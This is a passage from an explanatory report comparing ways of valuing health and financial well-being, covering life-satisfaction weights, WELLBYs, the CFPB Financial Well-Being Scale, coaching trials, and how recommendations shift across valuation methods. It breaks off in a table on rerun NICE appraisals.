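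| Problem | UK time trade-off | US life satisfaction | US mood yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems walking | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Some problems with usual activities | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Moderate pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Moderate anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.134 | 0.182 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression, before any extra deduction | 0.236 | 0.280 | 0.388 |

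Moderate anxiety counts about as much as some trouble walking under the UK weights, but more than eight times as much under weights based on life satisfaction. Suppose a health service is choosing between groups of patients who all have some other health problem too. Relieving 100 people of moderate anxiety would be worth as much as curing the walking problems of 103 people under the UK weights, or about 840 people under the life satisfaction weights.

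The figure of 840 is very rough, because Dolan's estimate for walking problems is not statistically different from zero. Even if that estimate were at the top of its margin of error, anxiety would count nearly three times as much as walking problems. The estimates for rare problems are much less reliable. Only three or four people in the sample were confined to bed, and the equation implies that being confined to bed raised their ratings by 1.85 points out of 10.

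Dolan and Metcalfe also concluded in 2012 that satisfaction weights would give mental health more importance, and a much larger study of patients found a similar pattern. Mukuria and Brazier used 15,184 responses from Cardiff hospital patients in *Exploring the relationship between two health state classification systems and happiness* (2011), and published the work in 2013 as *Valuing the EQ-5D and the SF-6D health states using subjective well-being*. They measured how much of the past four weeks patients had been happy, rather than life satisfaction. By their estimates, if a patient had a 75% chance of being happy at least most of the time, a mobility problem would lower that chance to 73%, moderate anxiety or depression to 32%, and extreme anxiety or depression to 11%. Some of this difference arises because asking people whether they are depressed is close to asking whether they are happy.

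*Subjective wellbeing versus utility* suggests that health values and well-being also differ because health questionnaires leave too much out. The working paper found that the AQoL-8D, which has more psychological and social content, fully explained people's well-being, while the EQ-5D was one of the two questionnaires least able to do so. *Can multi-attribute utility instruments adequately account for subjective well-being?* (2015) explores the same idea. Better questions could bring health values and well-being closer together overall. But the EQ-5D already asks about both anxiety and mobility, so missing questions are a less convincing explanation of why their relative weights differ so much.

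Valuing a harm by life satisfaction can produce a higher figure than valuing it by stated preferences. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) describes a study for a water company that estimated how flooding affects life satisfaction. Using those estimates, the guidance values the harm of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, compared with £101,500 from a survey of stated preferences. The guidance suggests that the survey figure may be lower because the survey asked people about reducing a hypothetical risk, while the life satisfaction ratings came from customers who had been flooded.

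### Associations and causes

A satisfaction weight is useful for choosing a treatment only if removing the problem would raise the rating by that amount. According to the Treasury's guidance, the most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials that measure well-being and from events, such as lottery wins, that come close to random assignment. Few such studies exist, so most weights come from surveys that compare people who differ in many ways besides the problem.

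Age can distort these comparisons. Dolan also analysed a British survey that followed the same households over time, and people with moderate physical limitations appeared more satisfied than people with none until he controlled for age. Older people tend to have more physical limitations, but they also tend to be more satisfied with their lives.

Personality is harder to control for. A gloomy man may describe himself as depressed and rate his life poorly without either answer causing the other. Dolan therefore compared each person's answers in 1999 and 2004, which removes the influence of any trait that stayed the same. The weights for mental health problems fell by 32% to 44% but remained larger than those for pain. This method cannot separate the effect of depression from that of a divorce in the same year, or show whether depression caused low satisfaction or resulted from it.

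Controlling for too much can also hide a real effect. Mukuria and Brazier found that worse physical functioning was associated with less happiness when considered alone, but with greater happiness once their equation included every other part of health. They suggest that physical problems make people unhappy indirectly, for example by limiting their activities. If back pain has forced the carpenter to stop working and the loss of work has made her depressed, an equation that includes all three will attribute much of the harm to the depression. An assistant that looked up only the weight for pain would underestimate what the operation could do for her. It would need evidence on how much the operation changes patients' ratings.

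Estimates of how income relates to life satisfaction also vary widely. Doubling household income was associated with a rise of 0.37 points in the US data but about 0.06 in the British data, and the British figure was even smaller when Dolan compared the same people over time. The surveys differ in country, design and health questions, so an adviser shouldn't treat either figure as the effect of a pay rise on a particular client.

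### The WELLBY and its price

Once analysts have a causal estimate, they can convert it to WELLBYs. If the operation raises the carpenter's rating by 0.5 points for four years, the gain is 0.5 × 4, or 2 WELLBYs. If the effect shrinks as she adapts, from 0.5 in the first year to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the next three, the gain is 1.2. If her husband's rating also rises by 0.1 for four years because he no longer has to care for her, that adds 0.4.

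The Treasury's 2021 guidance values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The 2026 Green Book refers readers to that guidance for the current value, and the OECD, in *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* (2025), still gives £13,000. The carpenter's 2 WELLBYs are therefore worth £26,000, with a range of £20,000 to £32,000, before any adjustment for later inflation or discounting.

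This price makes the method depend on stated preferences again. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower figure is meant to be as consistent as possible with the government's value for a QALY, and the upper one comes from estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The Green Book gives the value of a QALY as an example of stated preference valuation. An assistant that compares treatments can avoid this dependence only if it keeps the comparison in WELLBYs and doesn't convert them to pounds.

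### Comparing one person's points with another's

Adding WELLBYs across people assumes that a point on the life satisfaction scale means the same to everyone. Suppose the carpenter and her sister get equal relief from their back pain. The carpenter uses the whole scale and moves from 5 to 8. Her sister thinks nobody's life deserves more than a 7, and moves from 5 to 6. The carpenter's relief counts for three times as much as her sister's, only because the two women use the scale differently.

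A simple model shows how much of this researchers can correct. Let w be a person's actual well-being:

rating = a + b × w

Someone with a low *a* gives low ratings in general, and someone with a low *b* reports large differences in well-being as differences of only a few points. Comparing a person's ratings at two times removes *a*, which stays the same, but not *b*, which differs between the sisters. In a large trial, such differences should average out between the treated and untreated groups, but they will not when an assistant advises one person.

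People may also change how they use the scale. Dolan cites a German survey in which respondents moved away from the ends of the scale over the years. If a patient's rating drifts from 10 to 9 for this reason, a useless treatment could look harmful. A control group helps because its members should drift too, but it does not help if the illness or the treatment itself changes how people use the scale.

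### Unequal steps

The WELLBY also treats every step on the scale as equal, so raising one person from 2 to 3 counts the same as raising another from 8 to 9. Rethink Priorities cites preliminary evidence that most people reject this and would give up more years of life for a one-point gain near the bottom of the scale than for one near the top. They may think that the lower steps are larger, which would mean the scale is uneven, or that bad periods of life deserve extra weight even if the steps are equal.

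The best reply is that some conclusions do not depend on equal steps between ratings. Rethink Priorities notes studies in which using the size of the ratings or only their order made little difference to the results. Mukuria and Brazier used only the order of their five answers and still found that anxiety mattered far more than mobility. A WELLBY total, however, requires an assumption about how large the points are, because it adds them up.

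### The zero point

To value a longer life, analysts also need to know which rating is no better than being dead. The survey question does not mention death, and a prisoner who is not at all satisfied with his life may still very much want to go on living. Rethink Priorities tentatively suggests setting this zero point at about 2 out of 10, but calls the figure highly uncertain. The table shows how the zero point affects the value of one year of life, and includes 5 as an illustration.

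| Rating treated as no better than dead | An extra year lived at 7 | An extra year lived at 3 | A year at 7 instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 WELLBYs | 3 WELLBYs | 2 WELLBYs |
| 2 | 5 WELLBYs | 1 WELLBY | 2 WELLBYs |
| 5 | 2 WELLBYs | −2 WELLBYs | 2 WELLBYs |

Moving the zero point changes the value of extending life but not the value of improving it. Suppose a health service can either give ten people an extra year at a rating of 6 or raise the ratings of 45 people by one point for a year. With the zero point at 0, the extra years are worth 60 WELLBYs and the improvements 45. With the zero point at 2, the extra years are worth only 40, so the service should choose the improvements.

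Dolan doubts that researchers need to compare happiness with death. He would treat the lowest rating as equivalent to death, and points out that only 1.5% of responses in the British survey were that low. But equating the lowest rating with death is itself a choice of zero point, and it gives extra years the highest value that the scale allows. The small number of people at the bottom does not show that everyone above it would rather be alive than dead.

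Suppose the carpenter from the discussion of the time trade-off would rate a healthy year at 10, the lonely widower would rate one at 4, and back pain lowers each rating by 2 points. Curing the pain gains each of them 2 WELLBYs a year, an improvement on the time trade-off, which gave him a much larger gain than her. But an extra healthy year counts for 10 WELLBYs if it goes to her and only 4 if it goes to him, or 8 and 2 if the zero point is set at 2 rather than 0. The disability objection to QALYs therefore applies to WELLBYs too, but on behalf of unhappy people.

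### Hedonism, preferences or neither

The WELLBY in the Treasury's 2021 guidance is based on people's judgements of their lives. The guidance can make it sound like a hedonist measure, because it says that well-being "is about how people feel". Dolan thinks that better experiences are what benefits people, but he also recommends life-satisfaction weights as a starting point.

In his US data, higher income went with greater life satisfaction but not with better mood the day before. Being unable to perform usual activities lowered life satisfaction by 2.13 points out of 10 and mood by 0.30, but only about nine people in the sample had this problem. A hedonist should therefore prefer the mood weights, which give more importance to pain and anxiety.

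Life satisfaction may fit preference theory better. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant equates life-satisfaction theory with the global preference theory. He starts from the usual reason for accepting life-satisfaction theory, that people should have authority over what makes their own lives go well. Under hedonism, they lack this authority. Plant imagines a poor, often rejected artist who is miserable but judges her life better than the one she would have as an accountant. If accountancy would make her happier, a hedonist must say she is wrong.

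Most preference theories also deny people this authority, because they count desires people would rather not have, such as the craving in Parfit's drug example. The global version avoids this by counting only desires about one's life as a whole. Plant holds that judging one's life overall means comparing it with the life one wants. He answers the possible objection that judging and wanting are different states of mind by arguing that working out what one wants for a whole life already requires judgement.

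The argument is stronger for the ideal theory than for survey answers. A respondent may compare her life with her neighbour's, or with last year, rather than with the life she wants. Haybron doubts that most people have a settled way of adding up the good and bad in their lives. Plant replies that people with authority over their own well-being may judge it however they like. That reply defends the theory but makes the WELLBY less reliable, because two people who both answer 7 may be using different standards.

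Haybron also objects that satisfaction concerns whether a life is good enough, not how good it is. Someone who thinks his life is going badly can still be satisfied with it because it could be worse. Plant would instead define the theory in terms of how well people judge their lives to be going. But surveys still ask how "satisfied" people are, so the objection applies to the data even if it fails against the theory.

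If Plant is right, both methods provide evidence about global preferences, since the time trade-off also asks people which whole life they would prefer. An auditor therefore could not settle the disagreement over anxiety and mobility by choosing between preference theory and a rival, and would have to investigate why the methods differ. The public might misjudge life with a mobility problem, patients' wishes might have changed, or the regression might have missed part of the harm.

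The WELLBY fits even the global preference theory imperfectly, because it adds up yearly answers about life "nowadays". Adler and Dolan consider the lack of a lifetime perspective the main problem with satisfaction questions. Plant describes an old man who was very satisfied with his hard-partying student years but now thinks his life was going badly then. If his own judgement has authority, he can revise his view of those years, but a WELLBY total would keep the high ratings he gave at the time.

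Plant rejects life satisfaction as a theory of well-being but still thinks it can be useful evidence. Answering a life satisfaction question takes 30 seconds or less, while reconstructing a person's feelings over one day takes about 40 minutes, and people's judgements of their lives probably reflect much of what other theories value. An analyst who uses the ratings as evidence should look for separate evidence on mood when advising about money, because Dolan's two measures disagreed there.

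## Building and reading a financial well-being score

Money is only one of many influences on life-satisfaction ratings. Agencies that want to measure financial well-being alone use questionnaires such as the CFPB Financial Well-Being Scale, which converts ten answers into a score from 0 to 100. The score resembles a health value, but the scale's developers never asked anyone how bad it is to be in debt or to have no savings.

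### From interviews to ten statements

The CFPB's technical report (2017) traces the scale to interviews with 59 consumers and 30 financial practitioners. The interviews helped researchers define financial well-being by four elements: control over day-to-day money (present security), the capacity to absorb a shock (future security), freedom to enjoy life (present freedom of choice), and being on track for one's goals (future freedom of choice).

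The researchers then wrote statements, often in consumers' own words. They avoided dollar amounts so that people could answer relative to their own situation. After testing the wording with 19 consumers, they put 46 statements to 4,500 people in an online survey. A second survey tested 44 statements on 7,899 people. A third tested the best 12 on 1,000 people online and 1,000 by telephone. Ten of those 12 statements became the final scale.

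The researchers looked for statements whose answers correlated closely with answers to the others. They also wanted statements that would distinguish people at the bottom, middle and top of the range, and they made sure that the final ten covered all four elements. This procedure favours whatever the statements have in common. If many people cared deeply about being able to send money to relatives abroad, but this had little to do with how they felt about their savings and debts, a statement about it would probably have been dropped.

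### Item response theory

The scale's scoring uses item response theory, a statistical method also common in educational testing. A simple exam mark counts every question equally, but a hard question gives more information about strong students than weak ones, and a badly written question gives little information about anyone. Item response theory estimates these differences between questions from the answers.

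The model assumes that each person has a level of financial well-being, θ, which nobody can observe directly. Among people aged 18 to 61 who fill in the questionnaire themselves, θ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each answer earns from 0 to 4 points, with 4 for the most favourable. For each statement, the model gives the probability that a person at level θ will earn at least k points:

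P(at least k points) = 1 / [1 + e^(d_k − aθ)]

The cutoff d_k is higher for answers that require more financial well-being. The slope a determines how quickly the probability rises with θ. When aθ equals d_k, the probability is one half.

The statement that giving a gift would strain the respondent's finances for the month has a slope of 3.691 and a cutoff of 1.594 for three points. A person with average financial well-being therefore has a 17% chance of answering "rarely" or "never", and a person one standard deviation higher has an 89% chance. The statement that the respondent is concerned their money won't last has a slope of 2.221 and a cutoff of 0.425 for three points. The chance of an equally favourable answer rises only from 40% to 86%, so this statement distinguishes less well between the two people.

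Software can estimate slopes and cutoffs without observing θ because answers to the ten statements tend to rise and fall together. A statement gets a steep slope if its answers follow this common pattern closely. The full model also has one factor for positively worded statements and another for negatively worded ones, because wording affects answers too. The percentages above are calculated with both of those factors set to zero.

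To score a person, the software calculates how likely someone at each level of θ would be to give her ten answers. It weights each level by how common the model assumes it to be, takes the average, and converts the result:

score = 15θ + 50

The average for the reference group is therefore 50, and 65 is one standard deviation above it.

### Scoring one respondent

Many practitioners do not have this software, so the CFPB also publishes a lookup table based on total points. Suppose the carpenter with back pain is 45, has had to stop working, and fills in the questionnaire herself. The slopes in the last column come from the full model for people her age who fill in the questionnaire themselves.

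| Statement, shortened | Her answer | Points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could handle a major unexpected expense | Very little | 1 | 2.418 |
| Securing my financial future | Somewhat | 2 | 3.155 |
| Will never have the things I want in life | Somewhat | 2 | 3.094 |
| Can enjoy life because of how I manage money | Somewhat | 2 | 3.508 |
| Just getting by | Very well | 1 | 2.233 |
| Concerned that my money won't last | Very well | 1 | 2.221 |
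| A gift would strain my finances for the month | Sometimes | 2 | 3.691 |
| Money left over at the end of the month | Sometimes | 2 | 3.203 |
| Behind with my finances | Rarely | 3 | 3.413 |
| My finances control my life | Sometimes | 2 | 2.862 |
| **Total** | | **18** | |

The lookup table converts 18 points to a score of 47. The same 18 points would convert to a different score if she were older or if someone else had read her the questions.

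| Total points | Aged 18–61, reads the questions | Aged 62+, reads the questions | Aged 18–61, hears the questions | Aged 62+, hears the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 37 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 18 | 47 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| 30 | 63 | 67 | 65 | 62 |
| 40 | 86 | 95 | 91 | 87 |

The CFPB uses separate columns because people with the same underlying financial well-being may answer differently depending on their age and on how they take the questionnaire. If the carpenter gives the same answers on her 62nd birthday, her score rises from 47 to 50. Yet for people who read the questions themselves, eight of the ten statements have identical slopes and cutoffs in both age groups. Much of the gap between the first two columns therefore seems to come from the distribution of financial well-being assumed for each age group.

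The columns for people who hear the questions come from telephone interviews. They may not suit an assistant that asks the questions in a synthetic voice, so a developer would need to test whether they do before comparing the assistant's scores with published ones.

In any case, an adviser should give little weight to a change of 3 points. The scale has a reliability of 0.89 for people like the carpenter, so about 11% of the variation in their scores is measurement error. With a standard deviation of 15, the typical error is about 5 points.

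### Weights that ignore importance

In the lookup table, every statement counts equally. The carpenter gains one point if a gift would strain her finances "rarely" instead of "sometimes", and one point if she becomes one step less concerned about her money running out. In the full model, a statement counts more if it separates respondents more sharply, which is measured by its slope. The gift statement has the steepest slope and the statement about money running out has the shallowest. The slopes are not exact weights, because the cutoffs and the wording factors also affect the score. None of these numbers measures how much a statement matters to anyone's life. The carpenter may worry constantly about her savings and not care about wedding presents.

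The designers of the EQ-5D chose its questions, but members of the public valued the health states it describes, using the time trade-off. Consumers helped decide what the CFPB scale should cover, but nobody judged whether being behind with bills is worse than having nothing left at the end of the month. A life-satisfaction rating at least leaves this weighing to the respondent.

Without such judgements, the score can support fewer conclusions. An EQ-5D value of 0.5 for a health state means that two years in that state count as much as one year in full health. A financial well-being score of 50 only locates a person relative to other people. Rises from 20 to 30 and from 70 to 80 are the same number of standard deviations, but the first might end someone's constant worry about money, while the second makes a person who is already comfortable slightly more so. An analyst who adds up such gains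 across clients treats them as equally valuable without any evidence that they are.

### The theory in the definition

The CFPB's definition combines ideas from several theories of well-being. The first idea is felt security. The technical report describes financial well-being as a feeling of security and freedom, and calls the concept "inherently subjective". A hedonist could use some of the questionnaire answers as evidence about a person's well-being, because worrying about money is unpleasant. But the questionnaire does not record how much of the day a person spends worrying, or how pleasant the rest of the day is.

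Being on track to meet one's own goals fits preference-satisfaction theory, and the CFPB presents the score as a measure of success "in consumers' own terms". But as with life satisfaction, the answers record only what people believe, so the woman whose adviser secretly emptied her retirement account could still say she is securing her financial future.

Freedom of choice is closer to a capability view, on which well-being depends on what people are able to do and be, whether or not they choose to do it. The CFPB's examples include going back to school and working less to spend more time with family. On a capability view, a woman who can afford to cut her hours is better off for having that option even if she keeps working full time. A preference theorist would count the option only if she wanted it. Her answers to the questionnaire cannot establish whether she has the option, because she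 may not have worked out that she could live on a smaller salary.

These differences matter because people with the same money can give different answers. Suppose the carpenter's sister has the same income, savings and debts as she does. The carpenter takes "a major unexpected expense" to mean another year without work, while her sister thinks of a broken boiler. The sister says she could handle such an expense "very well". She answers "somewhat" when asked if she is just getting by, and "very little" when asked if she worries about her money running out. If her other answers match the carpenter's, she has 23 points and a score of 54.

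The carpenter can also raise her score by wanting less. She gives up her hope of opening a workshop. When asked whether she feels she will never have the things she wants, she now answers "not at all", and she agrees one step more strongly that she is securing her future and that she can enjoy life. Her total rises from 18 to 22 and her score from 47 to 52, although her bank balance has not changed.

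A hedonist would count this as an improvement if she really feels better. A capability theorist would say that nothing has improved, because she has the same options as before. Preference-satisfaction theory gives no clear answer because her wishes have changed, as they do in patients who adapt to illness. Better information can lower her score even when it helps her to plan, for example if she learns that her pension will be smaller than she thought.

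Scores are still somewhat related to people's circumstances. In the surveys used to develop the scale, they correlated at 0.64 with confidence about finding $2,000 within a month and at −0.43 with having been unable to afford food in the past year. The correlation with household income was weaker, at 0.38. In *Measuring Financial Well-being Over the Lifecourse*, Collins and Urban (2019) also found a wide range of scores among people with similar incomes in a survey of more than 6,000 US households. Some of that range must reflect differences in savings, debts and family obligations, and some may reflect different standards, but the survey offers no clean way to separate the two.

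A low score is still a useful warning. Collins and Urban compared people who scored below 48 with those in the middle of the range, controlling for income, age, education and other characteristics. The low scorers were almost 40 percentage points more likely to have gone without something basic, such as food or medical care, or to have worried about running out of food. An assistant that saw the carpenter's score of 47 would have good reason to ask about these problems.

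The score is a much weaker guide to how her life is going overall. Its correlation with a three-question measure of general well-being was 0.41, so each accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. Financial well-being tended to rise with age, while general well-being was lower in middle age than among the young and the old.

### Measures that ask about circumstances

One response to these problems is to ask about facts as well as feelings. *Development and testing of a comprehensive financial well-being measure* (Sticha, Lusardi and Sconti, 2023) presents a score that does this, made for the TIAA Institute, the research arm of a US retirement provider. The paper also describes the Financial Health Network's score, which is based on questions about people's spending, saving, borrowing and planning.

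| | CFPB scale | TIAA Institute score | Financial Health Network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10, or 5 in the short version | 10 | 8 |
| Content | Mostly how people see their finances | One question about circumstances and one about feelings in each of five areas | Mostly circumstances and behaviour |
| Weights | Equal in the lookup table, statistical in the full model | Statistical | Equal |

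The five areas in the TIAA Institute score are everyday expenses, emergencies, debt, long-term security, and support from family or friends. On debt, for example, one question is whether repayments prevent the household from addressing other priorities, and the other is whether the respondent is comfortable with the amount owed. In a survey of 1,723 US adults, 29% of Black respondents said debt did not constrain them, but 40% were comfortable with how much they owed. Among White respondents, the figures were 51% and 52%. A score based only on comfort would have understated the difference in how much debt constrains the two groups.

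The "objective" questions still rely on self-reports. Respondents rate how much they agree that they are "set up for long-term financial security", and someone with an inadequate pension may sincerely agree. An auditor should therefore not assume that "objective" answers were checked against financial records.

Sticha and colleagues ground their score in utility theory. They compare a person's financial situation to a bundle of goods and say that one situation should score higher than another only if the person prefers it. Such a score would directly apply preference-satisfaction theory, but their survey did not ask people to choose between financial situations, such as having more savings or owing less. Like the CFPB, they combined the answers using item response theory, so the weights again reflect how well each question separates respondents, not how much people care about what it measures.

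The TIAA Institute score correlated at 0.81 with the CFPB scale, and the two had similar averages (54 and 52). They differed more at the extremes of income. People with household incomes below $30,000 averaged 44 on the TIAA Institute score and 46 on the CFPB scale, while those above $100,000 averaged 65 and 59. Asking about circumstances may have widened the gap between rich and poor on the TIAA Institute score, although the two scores may also spread people differently over the range from 0 to 100. The choice between them probably matters little for a national average but could matter a great deal for someone who is deep in debt and not worried about it.

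### Choosing between the long and short versions

Even the choice between two versions of the same scale can affect the result. The CFPB's short version keeps five of the ten statements, and its user guide says that scores from the two versions are directly comparable. Heck, Ratcliffe and Tibbitts tested that claim in *Consumer financial well-being* (2025) by randomly assigning 5,768 US adults to one version or the other and scoring everyone on the five statements that both versions share.

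People who took the short version scored 0.9 points lower on average. That is close to the average 1.04-point rise an earlier CFPB study found between June 2019 and June 2020. The difference was 2.3 points among people with household incomes below $50,000 and was not significant among people with higher incomes. The share of all respondents scoring below 50, which the researchers classed as low, was 5 percentage points higher with the short version.

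The researchers suspect that the cause is negative wording, which appears in four of the five statements in the short version and six of the ten in the long one. The long version also opens with two positive statements, while the short one opens with a statement about never having the things one wants. The experiment did not separate the effect of wording from the effects of length or order, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

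Several pages later, people who had taken the short version also rated their financial well-being slightly lower on a separate question. The questionnaire may have briefly made some people worse off if financial well-being means feeling secure, but if it means having money and options, the result is only a measurement error, because nobody's finances had changed.

Changing versions complicates comparisons over time. Collins and Urban's 2016 data, from the ten-statement version, had an average score of 54. *Financial Capability in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 52 for 2018, from the five-statement version. The change of version could account for the whole drop, because Heck and colleagues found a difference of almost 2 points when they scored each version by its own method.

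### Recent US results

Lin and colleagues surveyed more than 25,000 adults in each wave and always used the short version, so their figures are easier to compare across waves.

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average financial well-being score | 52 | 53 | 50 |
| No difficulty covering monthly expenses | 50% | 54% | 44% |
| Satisfied with personal finances | 31% | 33% | 24% |
| Anxious when thinking about personal finances | 53% | 56% | 63% |

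Over the same three years, the share of people with enough emergency savings for three months fell from 53% to 46%. Lin and colleagues say that the average score has not changed substantially, which makes it look less sensitive than the other measures. But the units are different, and the score's three-point drop is roughly as large as the drop in emergency savings, even though it looks small against a maximum of 100. Three points is a fifth of a standard deviation, and if a whole population moved down by that much, a share that began at 50% would fall to about 42%.

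The Federal Reserve's *Overall Financial Well-Being* reports a newer, more positive result. Near the end of 2025, 73% of adults said they were at least "doing okay" financially, about the same as a year earlier. Because that figure comes from a single question, it cannot show whether scores on the CFPB scale have recovered since 2024.

### Two trials of financial coaching

The CFPB's *Financial Literacy Annual Report* (2026) gives rising well-being scores and falling debt as examples of how the agency judges financial education. Coaching is a good test of whether higher scores and lower debt go together. A coach meets clients regularly, helps them set goals and encourages them to follow a plan. Some AI money coaches now offer a similar service.

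The CFPB's *Financial Coaching* summarises a randomised trial that the agency commissioned of two coaching programmes for people with low and moderate incomes. Access to coaching improved money management and objective measures such as savings, debt and credit scores. People's confidence and sense of financial well-being improved along with their finances.

A later trial in Texas was less encouraging. Skimmyhorn and Turner (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching*, studied a free, year-long programme run by Catholic Charities Dallas. The charity recruited 634 people with household earnings below $58,000 and randomly offered coaching to half of them. The programme also helped participants find work and housing. About two-thirds of those offered coaching took it up, compared with 1.3% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for take-up to estimate the effect on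 people who worked with a coach.

| Outcome after about a year | Estimated effect of coaching | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 5.7 points higher | No |
| Debt held by collection agencies | $441 lower, from a control average of $2,934 | No |
| Has any savings | 12.1 percentage points higher | No (p = 0.058) |
| Uses a budget | 16 percentage points higher | Yes |
| Index of financial well-being | 0.065 standard deviations higher | No |

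Coaching may still have had an effect. The estimated fall in debt is 15%, which would matter to a poor household, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from chance. The credit score result is more informative because it rules out an average gain of more than about 22 points. The survey results, including those for savings and budgeting, come from only 55% of participants, and people with more education were more likely to respond.

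"Financial well-being" also meant different things in the two trials. Skimmyhorn and Turner's index combined mostly factual reports, such as whether people had savings, had overdrawn an account or had taken out a small, expensive loan. It was not the CFPB scale, and it did not measure whether the Dallas clients felt more secure about their money. An auditor who reads that a coaching product "improves financial well-being" should first find out which measure its developer used.

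Coaching also makes scores on the CFPB scale harder to interpret, because coaches work on people's goals as well as their money. In Dallas, clients discussed their goals and drew up a spending plan with their coach. If a coach persuades the carpenter to plan for a smaller workshop, she may feel on track and score higher without having saved any more money. That could be good advice, but a trial would need to measure her savings and debts as well as her score to show whether her finances had improved or only her expectations had changed.

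## Testing how far results depend on the valuation method

Health metrics have several competing valuations of the same health states, so an auditor can test how much the choice matters. The CFPB scale doesn't allow this comparison for debt, because the statistics that set its weights don't produce alternative valuations. To test a health metric, the auditor keeps the people, their questionnaire answers, the effects of treatment and the costs fixed, changes only the value given to each health state, and checks whether any recommendation changes. A change in score matters little if the recommendation stays the same.

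The carpenter's standard gamble answer valued her back pain at 0.90, and her time trade-off answer valued it at 0.80. Suppose she also marks it on a rating scale, a line from 0 for the worst health she can imagine to 100 for the best, and puts her pain at 64 and being dead at 10. Rescaled so that dead is 0 and full health is 1, her pain has a value of (64 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 0.60. If an operation would either cure or kill her, an assistant that maximises expected QALYs would recommend it whenever her chance of survival was higher than the value of her present state.

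| Risk of death | Standard gamble (0.90) | Time trade-off (0.80) | Rating scale (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Operate | Operate | Operate |
| 15% | Don't operate | Operate | Operate |
| 30% | Don't operate | Don't operate | Operate |

The recommendation doesn't depend on the valuation method at a 5% risk, but it does at 15%. An auditor can find such cases quickly by calculating the value at which the recommendation changes (0.85 for a 15% risk) and checking whether reasonable methods give values on both sides of it. This check doesn't show which method is right, although the standard gamble suits a decision that itself involves a risk of death.

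### Three methods, the same health states

When researchers ask the same people to value the same states in all three ways, the standard gamble usually gives the highest values, the time trade-off comes next and the rating scale gives the lowest. George Torrance, one of the developers of the time trade-off, described the gaps with a curve:

value = 1 − (1 − rating)^r

The exponent r was about 1.6 for the time trade-off in his 1976 work and about 2.3 for the standard gamble in later work on the Health Utilities Index. The table shows the results of applying each exponent to three ratings.

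| Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

These differences can reverse priorities. Suppose a health service can either give one person an extra year in the middle state or move several people from the middle state to the best of the three for a year. Under the rating scale, the improvement is worth more than the extra year if at least three people receive it. The minimum is four people under the time trade-off and six under the standard gamble. As with the Swedish values, higher values for poor health favour extending life over improving health.

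The curves describe group averages, and other studies have found different exponents, so they are unsuitable for converting one patient's answers. Even which method gives higher values can depend on how the tasks are worded. Part of the gap between methods comes from the distortions described earlier, such as probability weighting in the gamble and discounting in the time trade-off. Ratings have other weaknesses, since they require no sacrifice and people tend to spread the states they are shown along the whole line.

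The standard gamble and the time trade-off both record preferences, so different theories of well-being cannot explain the gap between their results. If an auditor finds that advice changes with the method used, committing to preference-satisfaction theory would not solve the problem.

### Three questionnaires, the same patients

Many studies compare whole metrics by giving the same patients the EQ-5D, the SF-6D and the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3). This is a looser test of the valuation method's effect, because the questions differ too.

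| | EQ-5D (three-level, older UK values) | SF-6D (original UK values) | HUI3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, anxiety or depression | Physical functioning, limits on one's role, social functioning, pain, mental health, vitality | Vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition, pain |
| Elicitation method | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Ratings converted to standard gamble values |
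| People who gave the valuations | UK public | UK public | Residents of Hamilton, Ontario |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | About 0.30 | −0.36 |

Two health measures can give similar averages but disagree about individual patients. *A comparison of the EQ-5D and SF-6D across seven patient groups* (Brazier, Roberts and colleagues, 2004) studied people with conditions such as lower back pain, leg ulcers and lung disease. The average SF-6D value was only 0.045 higher than the average EQ-5D value, but the two measures agreed poorly on individual patients, with a coefficient of 0.51 where 1 would be perfect agreement. The SF-6D values also covered a much narrower range.

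The SF-6D's narrower range matters most for very ill patients. Raising someone from the worst state to full health for a year gains 1.594 QALYs on the EQ-5D and about 0.70 on the SF-6D. Keeping someone alive in the worst state for a year loses 0.594 QALYs on the EQ-5D but gains about 0.30 on the SF-6D. The two worst states are not identical, but a patient whose health is bad in every respect will score at or near the minimum on both questionnaires.

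A study of cataract surgery suggests that not all of this is due to the standard gamble. In *Five preference-based indexes in cataract and heart failure patients were not equally responsive to change*, Kaplan, Tally and colleagues (2011) gave several questionnaires to 376 adults before and after the operation. A month later, the average HUI3 value had risen by 0.052, while the average SF-6D value had not changed. Both sets of values are based on standard gambles, so a more likely reason for the difference is that the HUI3 asks about vision and the SF-6D does not.

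The EQ-5D has no question on vision. NICE (2020) concluded that it works well for most conditions, but not for sensory disorders and some mental health conditions. An auditor who replaces one questionnaire with another is therefore testing the whole metric. To measure the effect of the valuation alone, the auditor has to apply different values to the same answers.

### Rerunning 39 NICE decisions

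The best recent evidence on real decisions comes from the UK's move to new values for the five-level EQ-5D. Biz and colleagues studied 39 decisions from 37 appraisals that NICE published between 2016 and August 2024. NICE gave the researchers the economic models behind the decisions, and they replaced the health values in each model while keeping everything else the same, including the effects of treatment on survival.

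The original models used values for the three-level questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate how patients would have answered the five-level one, using a survey in which about 50,000 people had completed both. They then compared the QALYs gained by each new treatment and its cost per QALY (the treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it provides). The last column shows each group's share of the 188 appraisals in NICE's analysis of its work between March 2023 and June 2025.

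| Type of treatment | Decisions rerun | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY | Share of NICE appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | 12.5% higher on average | 11.1% lower on average | 56% |
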